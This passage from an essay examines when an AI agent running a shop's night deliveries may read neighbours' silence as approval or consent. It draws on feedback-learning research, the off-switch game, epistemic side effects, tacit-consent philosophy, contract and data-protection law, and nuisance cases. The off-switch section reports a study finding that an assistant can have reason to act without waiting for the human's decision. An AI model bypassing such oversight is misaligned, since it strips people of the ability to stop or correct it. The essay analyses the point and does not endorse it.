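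A comparison of two cities can't rule out other explanations. Residents of Gary may have understood the choice and preferred smoke to unemployment. They would still have had an objection to the smoke, but their jobs would have mattered more to them. An agent looking at the complaints from Gary in 1955 could not have told whether residents were resigned to the smoke or had weighed the trade-off and accepted it. It would have needed to find out what residents thought would happen to them, and to the mill, if they complained.

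People may also stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Preferences are adaptive in this sense when people come to want less because less is available, without choosing or noticing the change. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have lived in poverty for years often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and give up hoping for more, so their reported satisfaction makes their lives look better than they are. Such people would be silent even if complaining were easy, safe and certain to work.

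The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that powerful people can avoid conflict by shaping what others perceive and want, so that the others never form a grievance. If he is right, a complete absence of complaints might result from a great deal of power. But it is hard to tell when this has happened. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) reports a common criticism, that Lukes defines people's interests by what they would hypothetically want. Their actual preferences then do not count as evidence of their real interests, so an observer has to decide what those interests are. Even Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, whose work on hidden power Lukes extended, accepted that if everyone in a community held the same beliefs, nobody could tell whether the consensus was genuine.

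The critics have a good case against an agent that overrides what people want in the name of interests they deny having, but a much weaker case against the general idea of unfelt grievances. The neighbour who breathes the exhaust has no grievance yet, but would very likely have one after learning what is in the air. The agent can predict this without a theory of false consciousness. It has much weaker grounds for attributing a grievance to the neighbour if he knows all about the fumes and still doesn't mind.

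Noise that people have got used to falls between these cases. If a neighbour now sleeps through the lorries, most of the original reason against them has gone, but it remains if the neighbour still wakes at 2 a.m. and has only stopped expecting a full night's sleep. The neighbour would tell the agent they are used to the noise in either situation, so the agent would learn more by asking whether they wake up.

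### How learning systems have read silence

Researchers who train software with human feedback have also had to decide what to do when no feedback comes. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, began with dog training. If a trainer gives treats for good behaviour and otherwise does nothing, the lack of a treat means the dog got something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, the lack of a scolding means the dog got it right.

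One model of trainers' silence has two main parameters. A trainer stays silent with probability μ+ after an action they think is correct, and with probability μ− after one they think is incorrect. If μ+ is 0.1 and μ− is 0.9, and the trainer judges every action accurately, silence is nine times as likely after a mistake as after a correct action. If the two parameters are equal, silence carries no information. The model also accounts for trainers' errors of judgement, which make silence less informative.

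In two online studies, people taught a virtual agent a simple behaviour over 227 training sessions. In 125 sessions, more than half, the trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, so silence usually meant the agent had made a mistake. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both. Trainers mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions in only six sessions, and rarely responded to anything in three. Treating silence as approval therefore suited fewer than 3% of the sessions.

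A complaints line is different, because hardly anyone rings a shop to praise its quiet lorries, so the neighbours' μ+ is close to 1. Their silence is therefore evidence that all is well, but this evidence weakens as μ− approaches 1, and a neighbour with a 0.05 chance of complaining when disturbed has a μ− of 0.95. Loftin and colleagues built algorithms that infer a trainer's strategy during training and can then learn from silence too. These algorithms needed less feedback than ones that treat feedback as a numerical score. But they can infer the strategy only because the trainer sometimes responds, and the shop's neighbours never have.

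Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tested learners that assume a meaning for silence. Twenty-six participants watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They were silent about 30% of the time. A learner that took silence to mean "good" did better than one that took it to mean "bad", even when the experimenters had told participants that silence would mean "bad".

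The researchers noted that this result has a simpler explanation than silence meaning approval. The play in the videos was much better than random, and the learner did better when they labelled every action "good" than when they labelled every action "bad". Assuming that silence means approval works well when most actions are good, but most of an agent's side effects may not be, given Amodei and colleagues' reason for expecting them to be bad on average.

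The instructions also mattered. Telling people how a learner will interpret their silence does not guarantee that they will use it that way. On one game board, learners averaged 413 when their teachers had no instructions about silence. When the teachers knew that the learner would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, the average fell to 371, barely above the 354 of a learner with no teacher.

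Other researchers have looked for reactions that people don't decide to report. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) used the facial reactions of people watching an agent whose performance determined their pay. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon recalled an online game in which players' faces, gaze and head movements predicted fairly well which behaviour they preferred in the agent they were playing with. Language models can similarly learn from how users continue a conversation, as in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024).

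In a more recent experiment, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), a robot learned from recordings of the electrical activity in observers' brains rather than from their visible reactions. For several observers, it performed about as well as a robot with a detailed reward written for the task, even though the brain signals were noisy.

Such methods could help with a person who is present and reluctant to speak. They would do little for the shop's neighbours, who are in bed, abroad or unaware of the fumes, and so show no reaction the agent could read. Pointing a camera at a neighbour's bedroom window to learn whether the lorries were a nuisance would invade their privacy, giving them a stronger reason to complain than the lorries did.

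### What an unbroken vase shows

People's surroundings are also evidence of what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that starts work in a room where Alice has been living. Alice tells it to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. But the vase is still intact after Alice has walked around the room for some time, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

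Their algorithm takes each set of preferences Alice might have and works out which paths she could have taken and how likely those paths were to leave the room as the robot found it. It then picks the preferences that make that state most probable. In small simulated worlds, the robot learned to walk round the vase even though it was given no penalty for breaking it. It also learned that Alice wanted a toy train kept running, so it fetched a battery for the train. Methods that penalise change in general also avoided breaking the vase, but they treated using the battery as a side effect to avoid.

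The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. Alice had never had an opportunity to break the vase, so its being intact was no sign that she had taken care to avoid it, and the robot walked straight through it. When the researchers had the robot assume that Alice might have started anywhere in the room, it considered paths on which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase. Similarly, the absence of complaints in a log is informative only if someone might have complained.

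Under this approach, the shop's agent would look at the street as it was before the deliveries began. If the neighbours had gone to some trouble to keep their nights quiet, with thick curtains or an agreement about parties, the agent has evidence of an objection that nobody has voiced. An agent that started fresh on day 61, after 60 nights of lorries, would find the noise already part of the street's normal state and could mistake its predecessor's side effect for something the residents had chosen.

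Shah and colleagues also pointed out that people value some things that no human effort produced. We want oxygen in the atmosphere, but nobody put it there, so their algorithm would not infer that anyone cares about it. The same is true of clean soil under the yard, which the neighbours may never have thought to protect. The original method also had to consider every possible past, which is practical only in tiny worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, a follow-up, addressed this by having the system learn which features of a situation to track.

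### Approval from someone who knows less

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple model of a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a human either switches it off or lets it go ahead. A human who lets it go ahead has not objected. In the original game, the robot could rely on the lack of objection because the human was rational and knew everything the robot knew, and so would have stopped any harmful action.

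Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows so much. In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant does not. The assistant knows whether its code is the legacy kind, which suits version 1.0, or the modern kind, which suits version 2.0, but the user does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

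| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always waits for the user's decision. A user on version 1.0 expects −1 from letting the code run, so they stop it. A user on version 2.0 expects +2 and lets it run. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair would do better if the assistant ran legacy code without asking and waited only when it had modern code, which would raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

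Garber and colleagues were mainly interested in shutdown, and the example shows that even an assistant acting in the user's interests can have a reason to bypass the off switch. It also shows how little an uninformed person's silence can mean. If the assistant always waits, a user on version 2.0 never objects, even though half the time the code is the kind that fails. The user is making a sensible bet about code in general, not judging this code. Similarly, a neighbour who sees the cooling unit in the yard and says nothing may be judging only its noise.

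Garber and colleagues proved that the AI loses nothing by always waiting for the human's decision if the human knows everything the AI knows. The same holds if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed. So if the shop's agent has a reading of the fumes, it can make the neighbours' later silence more informative by telling them about it. More information never lowers the best average payoff the two can reach, but in some games the AI waits less often when the human learns more, though not everything, or when the two can exchange only a little information.

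These results assume that the human and the AI want the same outcome, that the human is perfectly rational, that waiting costs nothing and that they play only once. The owner and the neighbours want different outcomes, and complaining takes effort. The shop's agent therefore has less reason to trust silence than the assistant in the game does.

### Silence that the agent causes

An agent can also change what people believe. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) introduced the term for changes in people's knowledge or beliefs that were not part of an agent's goal. For example, if someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, you go on looking forward to it. In a talk with the same title, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because people can see and respond to a broken vase but cannot inspect a false belief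 in someone else's head.

The researchers tested a way to avoid some of these effects in a simulated kitchen that a robot uses before a human does. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward based on how well the human can expect to do afterwards, given what the human has observed. In one test, a sign warned that the floor was wet. If the robot took the shortest path, it would knock the sign over, and the human would think the floor was dry and slip. With the extra reward, the robot went around the sign. Another robot, which took the human's interests into account but assumed the human could see everything, knocked it over.

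True beliefs can mislead too. In another test, an open cupboard let the human see some food but not that it had expired, and the human ate it and fell ill. The shop's agent could similarly mislead the neighbours by telling them, truthfully, that the cooling unit had passed a noise inspection. Some of them might conclude that the unit was safe and never ask about the fumes.

Klassen and colleagues wrote the human's possible plans by hand, which would be much harder outside a toy kitchen. Their reward also penalises a false belief only if it leaves the human worse off. Suppose the agent hires cheaper lorries with no markings, and the neighbours conclude that they belong to the bakery. If the shop would have ignored their complaints anyway, the mistake leaves them no worse off, so the reward gives the agent no reason to correct it. But the mistake would still make the neighbours' silence weaker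 evidence that the lorries do no harm. If it cut each neighbour's chance of tracing the noise from 0.5 to 0.05, the same empty log from fifty independent neighbours would leave the chance of harm at 16% instead of 2%.

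## When silence counts as consent

If the neighbours have agreed to the night deliveries, the shop's agent may continue them even though the noise wakes people, which evidence alone could not justify. An agreement is also harder to overturn. An agent that treats the lack of logged complaints as evidence has to reconsider as soon as somebody complains, say on day 61, whereas a neighbour who had agreed to a year of deliveries would have little ground to complain then.

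A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, distinguished two senses of "consent" that are easy to confuse here. In the attitudinal sense, people consent to something if they approve of it. In the "occurrence" sense, consent is an act by which one person gives another a right to do something that only the first person could normally allow, and takes on a duty not to interfere. People can consent in one sense without consenting in the other. A member who stays quiet when the chair of a meeting asks for objections can consent in the occurrence sense without approving. A neighbour who works nights and enjoys chatting to the lorry drivers approves of the deliveries but has not given the shop permission for them.

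### The meeting and the leaflet

Simmons first published his conditions for tacit consent in a 1976 article. His example is a chairman who announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00, not on Thursday as usual, that everyone must attend, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. The members have thereby given the chairman a right to move the meeting and have taken on an obligation to turn up. Simmons did not regard this as a weaker kind of consent. "Tacit" describes only how the members gave it. He held that silence is a sign of consent under five conditions:

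1. The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a definite and reasonably long period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from misunderstanding the situation, the procedure or the deadline. The fourth rules out silence from people who are unable to object, such as board members who could dissent only by doing a perfect back handspring. The fifth would fail if the chairman were also the local magistrate and imprisoned anyone who disagreed with him. Simmons accepted that silence under such a threat could be called genuine consent that does not bind, but he thought the label mattered little because the person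 has no obligation either way. Ordinary awkwardness is not a threat, so members who keep quiet because the chairman makes them nervous, or because he might not give them a lift to the station, have still consented.

The shop's agent has not asked anyone anything, so 60 days without objections do not meet the first condition for anyone. Suppose instead that it had put a leaflet through every door before the deliveries began. The leaflet says lorries will arrive at 2 a.m. from the first of next month, gives a number to ring by the 20th of this month, and says the shop will take silence as agreement.

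| | Woken neighbour | Neighbour abroad | Neighbour breathing the exhaust | Children not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the shop wants consent | Yes | No | For the lorries only | No |
| Has time to object and knows how | Yes | No | For the lorries only | No |
| Knows the deadline | Yes | No | For the lorries only | No |
| Could object fairly easily | Yes, if someone answers the phone | No | For the lorries only | No |
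| Would not suffer badly for objecting | Usually | Usually | Usually | Does not arise |

The last row depends on what power the owner has over the neighbour. If the owner is also the woken neighbour's landlord and might end the tenancy, the fifth condition fails. Unfriendly service at the till is more like losing the lift to the station. The condition might also have failed in Gary, the steel city that was slow to act against its polluted air, if residents kept quiet because they feared for their jobs.

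Silence can give permission only for what people were asked about. The third neighbour read the leaflet and stayed quiet, which may count as agreeing to lorries at 2 a.m., but not to the exhaust, which the leaflet did not mention. Simmons added in *Consent* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that apparent consent may not bind people who have been misled or who lack crucial facts through no fault of their own. So a true but misleading notice about the cooling unit's noise inspection would not give the shop permission for the exhaust.

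The woken neighbour seems to meet all five conditions, yet it is odd to say that this neighbour has agreed to anything. The chairman's position entitles him to put a question to the board, and the members know what their silence will mean because they have joined a body that works this way. The shop has only announced what its neighbours' silence will mean, and much of the dispute about weaker accounts of consent is over whether it can do that.

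### Consent by staying put

Political philosophers became interested in tacit consent because hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey a government. Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that people tacitly consent to a country's laws if they own land there, lodge there for a week or merely travel on its roads. He thought they were obliged to obey only for as long as they did so. An agent could similarly argue that the neighbours have consented to the deliveries, because they know about the lorries and have not moved away, and some of them buy milk that the lorries bring.

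Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country can amount to consent only if people think they have a choice. A poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would die if he jumped into the sea. Such a man does not accept the captain's authority by remaining on board.

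The neighbours were also asleep when the lorries first arrived. Their case is less extreme than that of Hume's passenger, who would drown if he left the ship, because they can move house. But moving is too expensive to be a reasonable way to refuse a delivery, so it fails Simmons's fourth condition. Hume thought that a foreigner who settles in a country, already knowing its government and laws, comes closest to giving tacit consent. The nearest case on the shop's street would be a tenant who rented a flat opposite the yard after the landlord had described the lorries.

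An agreement can still bind someone who had no good alternative. Teaching notes from Pomona College compare the ship example with a passage in Hume's earlier *Treatise*, where a dangerously wounded man promises to pay a surgeon and has to keep his word. Hume thought this promise differs from one extracted by a robber because enforcing it is useful to the public. It also seems relevant that the surgeon did not inflict the wound, whereas the shop made the noise that it would be asking the neighbours to put up with or flee.

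Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, defended Locke against Hume using another of Locke's examples, a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. The man stays willingly even though he cannot leave. Puryear argued that most people in liberal democracies likewise stay because they want to, and guessed that fewer than one in ten Americans would leave if they could. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that nobody without an exit can stay voluntarily. But Puryear added that people who willingly live in a country need not willingly accept its authority. Similarly, the shop's neighbours may stay because they love their street and still hate the lorries.

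Simmons thought Locke had confused acts that express consent with acts that bind people as if they had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to, because it would be unfair to play and then ignore them. Simmons argued that if people who use a country's roads and police owe it obedience, the reason must be fairness or gratitude. The neighbour who buys milk at 7 a.m. may similarly owe the shop some tolerance. But the agent would have to argue openly for how much noise a customer should in fairness put up with, and could not simply claim that the customer had given permission.

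### Consent without meaning to

Simmons required consent to be intentional, and called the idea of binding people through unintentional consent absurd. Several philosophers disagree. Puryear once walked into a port terminal in Barbados after reading a sign saying that anyone who entered would be taken to have consented to a search. Puryear only wanted to get into town, but an officer who carried out a search would still have had Puryear's consent.

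The philosopher Joseph Raz also dropped the requirement of an intention to consent. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, his 1986 definition covers any action or omission by someone who believes that it will change what another person has a right or duty to do, that it will do so because they act with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. A visitor who walks past a notice of a park's rules can meet this definition while intending only to enjoy the park. A neighbour who goes to bed at eleven does not meet it, because people do not believe that going to bed will change what a grocer is allowed to do.

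Other accounts do not require even that belief. Puryear held that it is enough if people could reasonably be expected to know what their behaviour means. Suppose a party's host announces that any guest who stays past ten agrees to help pay for the cleaning. On Puryear's account, a guest who hears this but loses track of time and is still there at half past ten has to pay. Edward's *Unintentional Consent* changes the board meeting example so that one member is daydreaming when the chairman asks for objections. The other members could naturally tell the daydreamer afterwards, "If you did not object, you consented." Edward argued that requiring people to be responsible for giving the sign of consent protects them enough from accidental agreements, without also requiring that they intend to consent. The daydreamer meets this requirement because they are responsible for not listening. As Puryear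 pointed out, Simmons himself later accepted that a man who orders food in a restaurant must pay if he should have known that restaurants charge.

Edward's argument about the daydreaming board member is persuasive, but it doesn't cover neighbours who throw away an agent's leaflet unread. The board member took on a duty to pay attention by joining the board, whereas the neighbours have no duty to read a grocer's leaflets. The port, the park and the party also differ from the neighbours' case, because whoever sets the terms there controls the place, and a visitor can refuse the terms by staying out. Philosophers can argue about whether a state has comparable control over its territory, but a shop has none over other people's bedrooms, so it cannot decide that silence there counts as consent.

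The other silent parties would be even harder to hold responsible. The traveller was not careless to go abroad, and nobody is negligent for not noticing an odourless gas.

### The absence of dissent

In a recent defence of tacit consent, *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which other evidence can rebut. This reading brings tacit consent closer to the agent's original inference, because an agent that adopted it would again have to judge how strongly silence indicates agreement. Silence from a neighbour who rarely complains is too weak a basis for presuming agreement.

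In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) proposed understanding tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, and treated it as one part of what makes a government legitimate. The shop's neighbours seem to meet this definition, since the agent's log contains no dissent. In *Political Legitimacy of Democratic States*, the abstract of a talk, Cíbik described free and fair elections as a first step towards legitimacy and people's acceptance of the electoral system as a second. The neighbours have never voted on the lorries, so even if they accept them, the first step is missing.

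Ruling a population also differs from waking a particular person. A government might need only a certain level of acceptance across the country, which it could have even if some citizens object, but permission to wake someone has to come from that person. If the agent applied Cíbik's definition outside politics, it would have to conclude that all four silent parties had consented, including the children, who do not exist and so have not dissented.

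### Silence in contract and data protection law

In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), the English Court of Common Pleas considered whether one person can decide what another's silence will mean. An uncle thought he had bought his nephew's horse for £30, while the nephew thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s). The uncle offered to split the difference and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine". The nephew never replied, but when he auctioned his farm stock, he told the auctioneer that the horse was already sold. The auctioneer forgot and sold it anyway. The uncle sued the auctioneer and lost.

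Mr Justice Willes found that the nephew had meant his uncle to have the horse, but only "in his own mind", and had neither told his uncle nor bound himself. The uncle had no right to impose a sale that would stand unless the nephew wrote to refuse it. The nephew therefore approved of the sale without consenting to it, and the shop's leaflet has the same defect as the uncle's letter. Mr Justice Keating thought the case would have been harder if the uncle had sued the nephew, and some lawyers have since argued that the nephew accepted the offer by his conduct. Neither point would help the shop, because its neighbours have done nothing that resembles accepting.

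American law lists some exceptions. Open Textbooks' *Exceptions* (2016) takes three from the Restatement, an influential summary of contract law:

- People accept by silence if they take the benefit of a service that they could have refused and had reason to know was not free. A homeowner who says nothing while a carpenter mends the porch has to pay.
- They accept if the offer said that silence would be enough and they stayed silent intending to accept. On these terms the nephew might have sold his horse.
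- They accept if past dealings make it reasonable to expect them to speak up when they do not want something.

The contract scholar Samuel Williston, in *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, observed that silence can have many causes and stays ambiguous even when the offer says how the offeror will interpret it. That explains why the second exception also looks at what the silent person intended. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 310. Contract Formation* (2026), requires both sides to have understood that silence would mean acceptance. The woken neighbour gets no service from the lorries that they could have declined, never meant to accept the lorries, and has no history of such dealings with the shop, though a shop and its neighbours could build one up.

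Data protection law rejects silence as consent even in some cases that would satisfy Simmons. The European Union's *GDPR Recitals* (2016), which explain the General Data Protection Regulation, rule out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes as consent to the use of personal data. White & Case's *CJEU pre ticked checkboxes for cookies are invalid* (2019) reports that the EU's highest court applied the same standard to cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. Visitors who leave a pre-ticked box alone have not consented, even if they knew what it was for and could have cleared it with one click.

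This rule is reasonable for a website, because its visitor is present and can click "yes" in a second. If the shop needed an active yes from everyone on its street, one resident who never answers letters could stop the deliveries. But the regulation also permits some uses of data on grounds other than consent, and the shop's agent could take the same approach. If it judges that the need for fresh food justifies some noise, it can defend the deliveries on that ground without claiming that the neighbours agreed to them.

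### Standing by while someone builds

English law sometimes holds a landowner's silence against them. Suppose a man builds a garage on a strip of land he wrongly believes is his, while the true owner watches and says nothing. Under *Willmott v Barber* (1880), the owner lost the right to object only if five conditions were met. The builder had to be mistaken about his rights, and to have spent money or otherwise acted because of the mistake. The owner had to know of their own right, know of the builder's mistake, and have encouraged the builder, if only by keeping quiet.

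About a century later, Mr Justice Oliver relaxed these conditions in a dispute over shop leases in Bournemouth, reported in the Estates Gazette. He asked whether it would be unconscionable for an owner to deny something the owner had, "knowingly or unknowingly", allowed or encouraged another person to believe to that person's detriment. Sharing the builder's mistake was no longer enough on its own to protect an owner.

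Under either version, the landowner loses a right because asserting it now would be unfair, much as Simmons's baseball player has to accept the umpire without having agreed to. The woken neighbour might have trouble objecting after watching the shop spend £20,000 on a loading bay for the night lorries and telling the owner it was a good idea. The traveller has not encouraged anyone. The third neighbour would hardly be acting unconscionably by objecting to the exhaust after finding out about it, even if the shop had bought an expensive cooling unit by then. Rights that arise from long use follow separate rules, which require far more than 60 days.

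### What a notice would have to contain

The shop can get silence that binds, but it needs an active agreement first. The owner could invite the neighbours to a meeting and propose that, from then on, the shop will message them before any run of night deliveries and treat no reply as a yes. Those who sign up are then in much the same position as the board members. A message might read:

> May we bring up to three lorries to the yard between 2 and 3 a.m. on weeknights from 1 to 30 June? Each takes about 20 minutes to unload. The diesel cooling unit will run throughout, and its exhaust, which you cannot smell, drifts towards numbers 4 to 8. If you don't reply by 6 p.m. on 25 May, we will take that as a yes, as you agreed in March. You can refuse by replying NO or telling anyone at the till. You don't need to give a reason, and we will not hold it against you. If you refuse, the lorries will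 come at 7 a.m. If you agree, you can withdraw your agreement with two days' notice.

Suppose a shop's AI agent messages the neighbours to ask whether lorries can deliver at 2 a.m., and counts silence as consent. Silence can permit only what the message describes, so the message should say where the exhaust will go, and if the agent doesn't know, it has to find out before it asks. The neighbours should be able to refuse in person, because an agent trying to arrange the deliveries might lose some refusals if it also runs the only inbox for them. The shop must also be willing to deliver at 7 a.m. instead if the neighbours object. If it plans to send the lorries at 2 a.m. whatever they reply, it should tell them so and not count their silence as permission.

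The agent also needs to know that the message arrived. If the traveller signed up in March but has no signal in May, the agent should treat silence as neither consent nor objection. It should do the same for neighbours who never signed up, because the arrangement does not apply to them. Notifying those neighbours would still make their silence more informative. If a leaflet raised the chance that a woken neighbour complains from 5% to 50%, silence would lower the agent's estimate of the chance of harm from 20% to 11%, compared with 19% without the leaflet.

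The shop could not get permission for the fuel leak however it worded its message, because the children who will live beside the soil cannot receive it, and their parents' silence could not count as consent on their behalf. Locke thought a week's lodging was enough to show consent, but even he denied that a father could bind his children by any agreement.

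## Nuisance: which objections are reasonable

Town life would be impossible if neighbours needed permission every time they disturbed each other. So the shop may be entitled to make the night deliveries even if nobody on the street has agreed to them. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, judges use the law of private nuisance to decide how much neighbours must put up with. A *private nuisance* is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use or enjoyment of land, for example by noise, smoke or smells. As a rule only people with rights in the affected land can sue, but an agent could apply the judges' tests to the objections of anyone it disturbs.

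### The ordinary person

Jesse Rogers lived near a Catholic church in Massachusetts and was recovering from severe sunstroke. The church bell allegedly gave him convulsions. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *Rogers v. Elliott*, Rogers's doctor told Thomas Elliott, who managed the church, that the bell was injuring his patient and asked him not to ring it. Elliott kept ringing it as usual.

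In *Rogers v. Elliott* (1888), Rogers lost even though his objection was serious and he had raised it with the right person. Judge Knowlton of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that courts must judge a noise by its effect on people generally, not on anyone whose condition makes them "painfully sensitive to everything about them". Otherwise a factory might be unlawful towards just one neighbour, or become unlawful when a sick guest came to stay next door, and nobody could plan a business on that basis. Knowlton did not decide how Elliott should have treated the request "upon considerations of humanity".

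The same standard leaves out people with unusually strong nerves and people who have learned to endure a noise over many years. This makes it more useful to the shop's agent than the complaints log, because a neighbour who has stopped expecting a full night's sleep will not complain, even though an ordinary person in the same bedroom would still mind the lorries.

English judges use a similar standard. In the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023), Lord Leggatt traced it to an 1851 judgment that measured inconvenience by "plain and sober and simple notions" rather than "dainty" habits. He also approved of *Robinson v Kilvert* (1889), where heat from a cellar damaged unusually delicate paper that a tenant kept in the warehouse above. The tenant lost because the heat would not have harmed ordinary paper. By the same reasoning, a neighbour who records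 owls at 2 a.m. could not hold the shop liable for a faint hum that would bother nobody else.

Sensitive people can still recover their losses when the interference would have been a nuisance to anyone. In *McKinnon Industries v Walker*, a Canadian case from 1951, factory fumes damaged a florist's orchids. The company argued that orchids are delicate, but it had to pay for them because the fumes would have harmed ordinary plants too.

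Lord Leggatt thought judges allow for normal differences between people by requiring quite a high level of interference before they find a nuisance. A high threshold is sensible for a court that may shut down a business. But an agent that used the same threshold to decide whether anyone minded its lorries would miss many genuine objections that fall just below it.

### Give and take

Lord Leggatt thought the word "unreasonable" in the definition of nuisance explained nothing, because judges who call an interference unreasonable are only saying that it is unlawful, and they still need grounds for saying so. He found them in *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), a dispute about fumes from a neighbour's brick kilns. Baron Bramwell held that people may do what is necessary for the "common and ordinary use" of their land, provided they do it with proper consideration for their neighbours. Each of them will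 sometimes disturb the others, so a rule of "give and take, live and let live" benefits them all. The rule did not protect the kilns because making bricks there was an exceptional use of the land, even though a jury had thought it reasonable.

The rule can be hard on people. In a later case from Southwark in London, tenants in flats without sound insulation could hear their neighbours' televisions, quarrels and love-making. The lack of privacy distressed them, but they had no claim because their neighbours were only living normally.

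What is ordinary depends on the place. In *Sturges v Bridgman* (1879), Lord Justice Thesiger said that a nuisance in Belgrave Square, an expensive part of London, would not necessarily be one in Bermondsey, which was full of tanneries. Lord Leggatt denied that this gives rich areas more protection than poor ones. In practice, though, people who lived among tanneries had to tolerate more smells, and few of them were rich. Similarly, an agent that looked for streets where night lorries were already normal would keep sending more lorries past the same people's homes at night.

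Two limits on the locality test would help the shop's neighbours. In 1865 the House of Lords held that a town's character can excuse discomfort but not material damage to property, so if fuel from the shop's yard spread into a neighbour's garden, the shop could not rely on the street being industrial as a defence. In the UK Supreme Court's *Coventry and others v Lawrence and another* (2014), a case about noise from motor racing, Lord Neuberger held that a defendant's own activity can form part of an area's character only to the extent that it is not a nuisance. This would stop the shop's agent from arguing on day 61 that lorries at 2 a.m. were normal on the street because it had been sending them for 60 nights.

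Without those 60 nights, the agent would have a weak case on most residential streets. A shop needs deliveries, but it could have them at 7 a.m., so it doesn't need them at that hour. The case would be stronger beside a wholesale market that opens at three. Even there, the drivers would have to be considerate, which probably means turning off their engines while they unload.

### The viewing gallery

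The *Fearn* case was about museum visitors looking into nearby flats. In 2016 the Tate Modern art museum in London opened an extension with a free public viewing gallery on its top floor. From the south side, visitors could see into glass-walled flats about 34 metres away. By one estimate, 500,000 to 600,000 people visited the gallery each year, and many of them peered into the flats, waved or took photographs, some of which they posted online. After residents complained, the Tate shortened the opening hours, put up a sign asking visitors to respect its neighbours' privacy and told guards to stop people photographing the flats. The trial judge considered the sign and the guards almost useless.

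He still dismissed the residents' claim. He thought the gallery was a reasonable use of the Tate's land, and that the residents had chosen to buy glass-walled flats and could lower their blinds. The Court of Appeal also dismissed the claim, but because it held that the law of nuisance does not cover being overlooked. It thought the Tate would otherwise have been liable. The Supreme Court then found for the residents by three to two, although six of the nine judges who heard the case across the three courts had decided against them.

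Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, called the case straightforward. An ordinary person would find living under constant observation oppressive, "much like being on display in a zoo". Running a public viewing gallery is not a common and ordinary use of land, even for a museum in central London, so the Tate could not appeal to give and take. It also didn't matter that residents could use blinds or net curtains. People must protect themselves against their neighbours' ordinary activities, but someone using land in an exceptional way cannot make the people harmed responsible for avoiding the harm. So if lorries at 2 a.m. are exceptional on the street, the shop's agent can't answer the woken neighbour's objection by recommending earplugs.

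The Tate had also argued that the gallery benefited the public. Lord Leggatt suspected that the lower courts had been reluctant to let a few wealthy flat owners spoil the view for everyone else. He answered by quoting Bramwell again, who had pointed out that the public "consists of all the individuals of it". If an activity benefits the public overall, the people who gain from it gain enough to compensate those who lose. Lord Leggatt thought it most unjust to leave the neighbours to bear the loss. The residents therefore still had a claim, though public benefit could affect the remedy.

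Many American courts consider usefulness earlier. *Rogers* already mentioned the importance of the business that makes the noise. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, an intentional interference is unreasonable if the gravity of the harm outweighs the usefulness of the conduct. Gravity includes the extent of the harm, how well the disturbed activity suits the area, and how hard it would be for the person harmed to avoid the harm. Usefulness includes the conduct's social value and how practical it would be to prevent the harm. On this test alone, the woken neighbour's claim grows weaker as more customers benefit from the full shelves. Under the *Restatement*'s alternative test, an interference that causes serious harm can also be unreasonable if the business could compensate everyone in that position and still carry on.

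The dissenting judges in *Fearn* wanted a broader assessment than the majority did, though they did not adopt the American test. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, they would have asked what was objectively reasonable between the two sides, given the area. They thought the trial judge was entitled to find that the flats were unusual for the area and that residents could take normal steps to screen themselves. Falcon Chambers, a group of property barristers, notes that Lord Sales agreed that the gallery was not an ordinary use of land but did not think this was enough to make the Tate liable.

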